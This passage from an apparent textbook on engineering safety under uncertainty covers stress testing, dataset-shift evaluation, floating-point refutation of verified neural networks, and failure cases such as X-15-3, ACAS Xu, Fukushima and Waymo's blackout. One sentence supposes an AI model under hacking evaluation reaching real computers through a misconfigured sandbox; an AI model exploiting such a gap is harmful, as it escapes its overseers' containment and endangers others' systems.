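The check has to continue after deployment if conditions can change. Smith and Doyle proposed repeating the invalidation test on a working system. A slow rise in the noise and model error needed to explain the data may mean the machine is wearing out, and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. For the robot, the smallest shortfall that explains each stop might rise from 0.4 to 0.9 over several months, which would give the designer time to replace the brake pads before the shortfall passes 1.

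The framework of Fisac and colleagues adds an automatic retreat. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance at each height and vertical speed of a quadrotor. The assumed set at each of these states is an interval that contains the disturbance with 95% probability. Computing a new safe region took about two seconds in their experiments and can take minutes, which is too slow to respond to a gust. Between these updates, the software recalculates only the probability that the disturbance at the current state is inside the old interval. If new measurements move the estimate by one standard deviation, the probability falls from 95% to 83%. If they move it to the edge of the interval, the probability falls to 50%. When the probability is below a chosen threshold, a safety controller overrides the learning controller and moves the vehicle towards states with a higher computed safety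 value. The learning controller takes over again if the probability recovers.

This check was switched off during the flight in which a fan drove the quadrotor into the ground. When the researchers repeated the flight with the check on, the software quickly detected the mismatch near the floor, and the safety controller kept the vehicle out of the airflow from then on. In the flight where the vehicle's second disturbance bound was too permissive, the check intervened several times and kept the vehicle away from the ground until a better bound was ready.

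Fisac and colleagues give every state a safety value and prove that the vehicle remains safe if the bound is correct along one whole contour of equal value between its present state and danger, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. But the numerical methods they considered could check only about 25 points on a contour, and even that can be too slow in flight, so the experiments checked only the current state. This gives a much weaker guarantee, that the safety controller will keep the vehicle's safety value from falling at that moment, with probability at least equal to the current confidence.

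The theory also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of height and speed, and switching on the fan changed that function mid-flight. The successful retreat is therefore experimental evidence that the check can work outside the theorem's assumptions, though only from one vehicle and one fan. For conditions that change slowly, the researchers suggest giving recent measurements more weight. Like SafeOpt, the check also depends on the kernel, and a poor choice could make the software too confident in the old interval.

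The fan was also a fairly easy test, because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the measurements revealed the problem while there was still room to climb. If the warehouse robot starts braking 0.67 m from the shelf on a floor where w is 2, it can measure the weak deceleration almost at once, but by then it is too late, because it needs 1 m to stop. A better plan is to test the brakes for a twentieth of a second when the robot is 1.2 m from the shelf. The test uses at most 0.1 m and leaves enough room to stop at any shortfall up to about 2.1, as long as the floor there is as slippery as the floor next to the shelf.

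## Stress-testing inside and outside the set

Records cover only the conditions that occurred, so engineers also search for failures. The meaning of a failure depends on whether it lies inside the set of conditions the proof assumes. The designer has proved that her warehouse robot stops in time at any braking shortfall up to 1 m/s². If it hits the shelf at a shortfall of 0.8, something is wrong with the proof, the software or the stated safety property. (The property might protect only the robot's centre, for example, although its bumper sticks out by 0.3 m.) A collision at 2.3 is outside the set, so all three may be right, and she learns how much margin the robot has beyond the set, and in which direction.

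### Looking for counterexamples inside the set

*Falsification* is a search for a condition that makes a system violate its safety property. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a common method, in which engineers run a simulation, measure how close it came to failure, and let an optimization algorithm adjust the conditions to bring it closer. This works on systems far too large for a formal proof, but it generally can't show that no failure exists.

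Suppose the robot's software checks the distance to the shelf 20 times a second. It may then start braking 0.05 seconds late, after the robot has travelled another 0.1 m. In a simulation with this delay, the robot stops 0.07 m short of the shelf when w is 0 and 0.01 m short when w is 0.4. The search then tries higher shortfalls and finds a collision at 0.5. The theorem about stopping distances is still correct, but it applies to a robot that starts braking exactly two-thirds of a metre from the shelf, which this software doesn't always do.

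With one unknown, the designer could have tested w = 1 directly. A search is more useful when many things can vary at every moment. Oh and colleagues used one to choose how to push their four-legged robot, allowing forces of up to 50 N at any point on its torso and from any direction. Their controller withstood the pushes, but a more common kind of safety filter, which intervenes only at the last moment, kept the robot safe in only 38% of trials. That filter is safe in theory if its safety values are exact, but here a neural network had approximated them. The pushes were all within the assumed set, so a larger set wouldn't have fixed the problem.

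### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

Most proofs about neural networks treat the networks' calculations as exact, but computers round. In single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format can't store 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a certificate false. They looked for images that a verifier only just certified, where rounding might be enough to change the label. They tried 64 images with five standard ways of running the networks, and refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. They argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 still guarantees nothing, because the error can be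 much larger for some networks.

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, like the one worked out earlier for a lead of 0.5, usually have some slack because they overestimate how fast the scores can change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this slack is enough to cover floating-point rounding errors. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search found no false certificates among the test pictures at the usual radii. Murray then altered the weights of one classifier in a way that left its certificates unchanged but greatly magnified the rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search found that 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. After similar changes to the other two classifiers, it found that 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates were false. These are minimum figures,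 because the search could have missed some.

Rounding is therefore a serious concern when the network comes from somebody the designer doesn't trust, but a minor one when she trained it herself. Murray's remedy is to require that the lead exceed the Lipschitz allowance plus a separate allowance for rounding anywhere in the perturbation set. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted.

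The order of the calculations also matters, and it can vary with the hardware and software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the networks' actual outputs. A certificate should therefore state which computing environments it covers, as well as which pictures.

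### Searching for the likeliest failure

Outside the assumed set, a bare counterexample is often useless. Everyone knows that the robot will crash if its brakes do nothing. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest way to fail, and Lee and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The engineers supply a simulator and a probability model for whatever can vary, such as the wind or a pilot's decisions.
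2. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses these disturbances and the simulator moves forward.
3. Each choice earns the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely choices cost more.
4. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus. Any other run pays a penalty equal to its closest distance from failure.
5. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which choices lead to high scores while still trying new ones. It returns the best run it has found.

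Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one. Suppose the warehouse robot has 1.0 m to stop, which is enough for shortfalls up to 2. Either a patch of oil or a wet floor combined with worn brake pads would cause a collision. The robot meets oil on 1 stop in 1,000. If 1 stop in 10 is on a wet floor and the pads are worn on 1 stop in 50, independently, the combination has a probability of 1 in 500. Its logarithm is −6.2, compared with −6.9 for the oil, so the search should return the wet floor and worn pads.

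Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an American system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew, except that they obeyed each vertical instruction after a delay of three or five seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

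The 18% comes from an algorithm designed to cause collisions, so it isn't a collision rate for ordinary encounters. Across about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had roughly one near collision per 5,700.

The individual failures were more informative than the count. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system coordinated the aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot swerved suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Pilots almost never do this, so preventing these failures would not have justified the extra unnecessary alarms.

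The team also searched for encounters in which one system failed and another didn't. Across 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and the older system, TCAS, avoided it, and 39 on which the reverse happened.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ships. The algorithm steers several other vessels towards the ship under test, with a scoring rule that discourages abrupt changes of course. The simulator combines sealed components from different suppliers, so the algorithm has no access to the simulator's full state and relies on a memory of earlier observations. The trained algorithm still worked when the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version, so engineers may be able to reuse it when the software changes.

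### What a search can miss

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or their search had failed to find one. Any failure reported as the most likely is also just the most likely one found so far. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of algorithm Lee and colleagues used for the aircraft.

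Testing only the hardest cases can also miss failures. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving cars, describes a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration. Engineers who tried to apply such research considered these tests highly valuable, because differences in performance are clearest near the limit. But *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a car that passes the most critical test may still fail an easier one. The braking plan with a backup brake failed in this way, stopping the robot at a shortfall of 3 but not at the smaller shortfall of 1.05.

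A search also can't find failures that its simulator leaves out. The simulated aircraft had perfect sensors, so no failure could come from a faulty reading. The simulator omitted the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, which made sudden swerves look more likely than they are.

The probability model determines which failure is ranked most likely. If the robot's brake pads are worn on 1 stop in 200 instead of 1 in 50, the wet floor and worn pads have a combined probability of 1 in 2,000, and the patch of oil becomes the most likely cause. A designer who fixed only the most likely failure would work on a different problem in each case, so she should look at several failures and vary the probabilities she is least sure of.

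### Worst cases within a named shift

For a model that makes predictions about people, the worrying change is often in how an institution works. Suppose a hospital uses a model that diagnoses an illness partly from whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. Doctors there mostly order the test for patients who look ill, so the order itself is evidence of illness. It is much weaker evidence at a hospital that tests nearly everyone.

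Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator name this change and hold the patients fixed. They split the data's distribution into three factors:

P(patients) × P(test order | patients) × P(everything else | patients, test order).

Only the middle factor may change. The method finds the subset, of a chosen fraction of the data, on which the model does worst, while keeping the mix of ages and illness the same as in the full data. A φ-divergence ball around the whole dataset doesn't keep this mix fixed. When the researchers let all the model's inputs shift together, the worst case had a very different age distribution, so a hospital couldn't use it to evaluate its testing policy.

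The researchers tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. Using only data from the first hospital, the researchers found that the worst subset with a 23% testing rate contained 39% of the cases. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as its estimated accuracy on that subset. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of hospitals in the same network. The researchers also point out that emergency department data can't show how a model would do in intensive care, where things happen that the data don't contain.

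A fraction of the data is still an awkward way to express the size of a shift. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which the worst 20% subset has every healthy patient getting the test and no sick patient getting it, which no hospital would do. They instead add a number δ to the log-odds of a test, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

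| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% |
| 0 (original hospital) | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

A doctor can judge which of these rates are plausible, but she couldn't judge a Wasserstein radius this way. The evaluator can also use separate values of δ for healthy and sick patients and limit how far the two values differ. In this example, a decrease in testing reduced the model's performance more than an equal increase did, and a small increase in testing slightly improved it.

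To find the worst shift quickly, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss with a quadratic function of δ estimated from the original data. They tested this on a classifier that guessed gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 δ values for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. The one they examined in detail did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The approximation gives an estimate of the worst-case loss, not a guaranteed bound, and it is less reliable for large shifts. They warn that the result can be too optimistic if the named shifts leave out an important real change.

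Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how performance estimates are affected when the evaluator assumes the wrong kind of distribution shift. Their model predicts which users of a music service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, users may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some of the figures with zeros while the users' behavior stayed the same. The table shows the average error in the model's estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, under three assumptions.

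| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Specifying the right shift gave a much better estimate than ignoring the shift, but specifying the wrong one was worse than ignoring it. Leest and colleagues therefore monitor the pipeline for faults and reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates, but it depends on engineers being able to see which parts of the pipeline failed.

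Some variables that matter may be missing from the data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that ignoring unobserved variables leads to overestimates of how well a language model will perform in new conditions.

### Starting from the collision

Banks use *reverse stress tests* to look for dangers that their usual scenarios leave out. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts with a scenario, such as a fall in house prices, and works out its losses. In a reverse stress test, it starts by assuming that it has failed and looks for what could have caused the failure.

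For the robot with 1.0 m to stop, the unacceptable outcome is a collision, and a shortfall above 2 m/s² is enough to cause one. Info-gap theory gave the same figure as the robustness horizon of plan A. The designer now asks the mechanic, the cleaners and the people who load the robot what could produce such a shortfall:

- A wet floor already accounts for 2 m/s², so a little detergent in the water could be enough.
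- If the robot has two equal brakes and one fails, its deceleration halves to 2 m/s², and any further loss causes a collision.
- A ramp that drops 1 m in every 10 takes away almost 1 m/s², so the brakes need to lose only slightly more than 1 m/s² themselves.

She can also ask what else could cause a collision when the shortfall is only 1, the most that her proof allows. The robot then needs 0.67 m to stop, and any of these errors would use up the remaining 0.33 m:

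| What goes wrong | Error needed for a collision |
|---|---|
| The robot is travelling too fast | More than 2.45 m/s instead of 2 |
| It starts braking late | More than 0.17 seconds |
| Its sensor overestimates the distance to the shelf | More than 0.33 m |

None of these is a braking shortfall, so a larger bound on w would cover them only by accident. The designer can deal with some causes directly, by keeping the robot off ramps or testing both brakes every morning, and has to add the others to the assumed set. For this she needs people who know the machine, but no simulator or probabilities. If both brakes run off the same fuse and nobody she asks knows it, total brake failure won't be on her list.

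## Failures when conditions left the assumed set

People usually discover omissions like the shared fuse when something breaks. Engineers and researchers have documented failures in which a system met conditions that its designers had assumed would not occur. These failures involved four kinds of fault, all of which could affect the warehouse robot.

| Fault | How it could happen to the robot |
|---|---|
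| Set too small | The designer assumes a shortfall of at most 1 m/s², but the floor is wet and the shortfall is 2 |
| Wrong kind of change | Her set allows more wet stops, but no floor slicker than those in the log |
| Conditions changed later | The set fits the floor she measured, and then somebody polishes it |
| Part of the system left out | Her proof covers the brakes, but the software starts braking 0.05 seconds late |

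One failure can involve several of these faults. Calibration, which uses data to choose the size of an uncertainty set, is meant to fix sets that are too small. It helps with the other faults only if the data happen to include the missing change or component.

### Adaptive controllers that drifted into instability

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains as it runs, so that a machine with unknown properties comes to behave like the designer's reference model. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several such controllers stable over a very wide range of values for the machine's unknown coefficients. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these controllers could become unstable when the proofs' other assumptions were slightly wrong.

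All the proofs assume that the designer knows the machine's *relative degree*, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros in the equation relating output to input. The relative degree roughly determines how far the output can lag behind a fast input. In the simplest case, the proof relies on the lag being at most 90 degrees (a quarter of a cycle) at every frequency. The proofs also leave out disturbances.

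Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine that a designer would model as a first-order system with a time constant of one second. The simulated machine also had a component that responded about 15 times faster. Leaving this component out of the model hardly matters for slow signals. At 1 radian per second, the component reduces a signal by 0.4% and delays it by about an eighth of a second. At 16.1 radians per second, the machine lags by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the wrong direction. The first-order model predicts a lag of only 86 degrees.

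| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus a wave at 16.1 rad/s | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| Constant plus a wave at 8 rad/s | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Wave of height 0.5 at 16.1 rad/s | Unstable |
| Constant | Wave of height 0.5 at 8 rad/s | Seems to settle, then becomes unstable after several minutes |
| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Settles for a long time with some error, then becomes unstable |

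The slow failures come from the rule that adjusts the gains. The controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error times a measured signal. A disturbance adds the same wave to the error and the signal. If the two waves are in step and have height 1, their product averages one half, so the gain keeps drifting in one direction. The feedback gain in these simulations started at 0.65. The first-order model would stay stable however large that gain became, but with the fast component included, the machine is unstable above about 17.

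Reducing the disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

The model left out part of the machine, and the assumed set allowed enormous variation in the coefficients but no disturbances. Ordinary measurements would have shown that the model was incomplete and that disturbances were present. A test at 16 radians per second would have revealed the extra lag, and any sensor noise shows that the disturbance isn't zero. But calibration could only have exposed the problem, not solved it, because designers had no theorem that allowed for a realistic disturbance.

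In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended checking whether the incoming signals contain enough information to adjust the gains. If they don't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. He called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and noted that several practical systems already did something similar. So some controllers in use differed from the ones in the theorems, which may explain why some of them worked.

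The conclusions also became milder before publication. In a report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless these problems were fixed. According to the 1985 paper, the algorithms are acceptable where engineers can guarantee stability another way, such as by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

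Later designs limit how far the gains can move. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a projection algorithm in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to keep the adaptive gains inside a bounded region. They derive robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. In the example above, a limit of 10 on the feedback gain would stop the slow drift well short of 17, but the designer needs to know something about the fast component to choose that limit. The limit alone also wouldn't rule out the failure at 16.1 radians per second, because that failure began while the gains were still at values that would have been safe if fixed.

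### The loss of X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already played a part in the fatal crash of X-15-3, one of three American X-15 rocket planes that together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. The controller, called the MH-96, had no stability proof. It raised its gains until it detected oscillations that suggested instability, then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as possible throughout the flight. Its designers assumed that adjusting the gains would be enough to handle any change in how the aircraft responded.

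Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the accident of 15 November 1967 in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting a minute after launch, an electric arc in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin after half a minute, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

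*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll control, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near its peak altitude and entered a spin, and the MH-96's gains began to oscillate. With a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight with the same fault, even though the damaged control could supply only 6 degrees of movement instead of 30.

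The simulation by Dydek and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. They designed the new controller to tolerate a loss of control effectiveness, then tested it on a loss they had chosen to reproduce the crash. They set the controller's gains for ten points along the planned path, and its proof concerns flight near that path, so the proof doesn't cover recovery from a spin. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic loop.

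Barshi and colleagues put much more weight on the people and instruments that this simulation left out. The ground controllers told Adams that he was in good shape while their own data showed malfunctions, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted it. Adams also seems to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillations.

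The main fault was therefore that the design left out part of the system, though conditions also changed during the flight. Data from the aircraft's 64 earlier flights couldn't have revealed the arcing, because this was the first high-altitude flight to use the probe. A ground test of the probe under high-altitude conditions might have revealed it, but managers hadn't required one because they didn't consider the experiment critical to the flight. The oscillations were less surprising, since the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum.

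Designers have since added some of the missing parts to their models. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, describe a controller that accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. The surfaces on X-15-3 also reached a limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) covers both limits by filtering the controller's commands. The filter adds a lag and raises the relative degree, the quantity that caused trouble in the earlier proofs, so this design needs a more elaborate controller.

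### Collision-avoidance networks verified one answer at a time

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It tells the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports no conflict. An early prototype compressed its large table of instructions into 45 small neural networks, which became a popular test for verification software.

Most of the resulting proofs concern a single network output. For example, one property is that the network will output a turn instruction if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property can be correct even if the turn is too late or the next instruction reverses it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other when the networks give a new instruction every second.

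They made the problem easy for the system. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys every instruction immediately and exactly. Their method works backwards:

1. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks have only finitely many inputs.
2. It divides all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups. In a near collision, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation.
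3. It traces each group back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the right instruction to lead there.
4. If it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a near collision.
5. It replays that encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

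The method found failures in the original system within about a minute. In one, the system turned the aircraft back into danger after it had moved clear of the other's path. Another was probably caused by how the networks represent direction. As the other aircraft passed directly behind, its angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, and the instruction switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the near collision.

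Random tests would rarely have found these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches of the same size with the altitude difference shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged about 17 near collisions each, or 1 in 88,000 encounters. The batches with a shrinking altitude difference averaged 0.07, or about 1 in 21 million. In all the near collisions the random tests found, the aircraft using the system was flying at less than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

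The earlier proofs left out how the aircraft moves and which commands the networks give next. Calibrating the uncertainty radius couldn't have made the system safe, because it failed even under the nominal model, with perfect sensors and no disturbances.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a smaller set of conditions, in which the aircraft using the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to build the rounding into the real system. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

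### Verified software with unverified edges

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together to provide one service, such as a database. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are distributed systems with machine-checked proofs that their software meets its specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of all three and found 16 bugs. Many had serious consequences, including server crashes and wrong results.

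The proofs cover only part of each system. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* list things the verified code relies on without proof, including the operating system that sends its messages, the verification tool and the specification. Bugs arose at the interface between verified and unverified code, because the verified code depended on wrong assumptions about the unverified code.

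A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a customer's computer asks a bank's server to add £10 to an account, the reply gets lost, and the computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't require each request to take effect at most once, a program that adds £20 satisfies it, and a proof that the program meets the specification is still correct.

These bugs belong with the parts that a model leaves out. Testing helps more than calibration here, because there is often no quantity to measure. The operating system either delivers a message in the form that the proof assumes or it doesn't. The MIT notes suggest testing specifications and *fuzzing* the interfaces, which means feeding them many unusual inputs. The count of 16 doesn't show whether the proofs were worth the effort, because nobody knows how many other bugs they prevented.

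A test environment can depend on a similar false assumption. Suppose engineers test an AI model's hacking skills in what they believe is a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet, so the model can break into real computers. The remedy is to check the connection rather than calibrate an uncertainty set.

### A tsunami and a power failure

Neither of the next two systems had a formal proof, but both depended on assumptions about the conditions they would meet.

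The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a *design-basis tsunami*, the highest wave it was supposed to withstand. The original figure was about 3.1 m above sea level. TEPCO, the plant's operator, later raised it to 5.7 m and then 6.1 m. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 m reached the plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above sea level. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

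The set was too small, and the local record of past waves could not have shown how large it should be. Even if that record covered 400 years with no wave above 6 m, and each year were an independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability of such a wave would be about 0.7%. That allows up to a 26% chance of at least one in 40 years of operation. Physical modelling gave a more useful estimate. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima could produce a wave of up to 15.7 m at the site, but it hadn't built defences against one by 2011. Because this estimate was close to the height of the real wave, better calibration alone wouldn't have been enough.

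Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with a condition their designers had included in the assumed set. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to officials cited by Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions and others stopped in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them. The company suspended its service.

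Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car also occasionally asks for confirmation that it is making the safest choice. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" (quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*). The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) names the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights as the main causes of the gridlock.

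A small increase in demand can produce a long queue. Suppose the company can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, most cars get a quick reply. If 12 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 2 every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the last will wait 12 minutes. A car that waits at a junction also blocks the cars behind it.

The design apparently allowed for many dark traffic lights on different occasions, but not for thousands at once. Data from ordinary days would therefore have made the system look better than it was. A car might handle 99.9% of isolated dark lights, but that figure assumes that someone is free to answer its requests. In a blackout the lights fail together, like the robot's stops on a floor that stays oily all day. Waymo could have found the weakness before a blackout by simulating simultaneous requests from a large part of the fleet.

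### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

All of these cases are on record because something failed or because somebody looked for a failure. Rohrs and colleagues chose a wave at exactly the frequency where the machine lagged by 180 degrees. Bak and Tran started from near collisions and worked backwards. Fonseca and colleagues could examine three systems because other researchers had published them. A company's private software rarely gets outside review of that kind. The X-15 and Fukushima accidents led to official investigations. In San Francisco, the cars stopped on public streets where people could film them.

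A failure rate also needs a denominator, the number of systems or operations in which the same failure could have happened. The same list of six failures could have come from 60 assumed sets or from six million. Waymo's 7,000 dark signals don't give a rate either, because the company counted the signals its cars got through but gave no matching count of those where its cars got stuck.

X-15-3 crashed on its 65th flight, so its crash rate can be estimated, though only roughly. If every flight had the same independent chance of a crash, that record would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 18. Assumptions may have failed more often than the aircraft crashed. On earlier flights, conditions may have left the range the designers had in mind without doing any harm, just as a car with good brakes can avoid a collision when the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.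 Nobody would necessarily have recorded this.

Simulations can give failure rates, but only for the conditions researchers choose. The figure of 1 near collision in 88,000 comes from encounters with speeds and directions spread evenly over the whole operating range, and real air traffic isn't spread that way. Similarly, the SafeOpt violation rates apply to functions the researchers generated. The studies of robust methods on tabular data measured lost accuracy but didn't check for broken certificates.

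The selection also affects which faults appear in the list. A set that is slightly too small may cause no visible failure for years if the system has some slack, while a missing component can cause a dramatic failure that investigators trace and publish. Four of the cases with a clear technical cause involve a missing component, but that doesn't show that missing components are the most common fault. To find out, operators would have to record whether conditions stayed inside the assumed set on every run, including runs without a failure.
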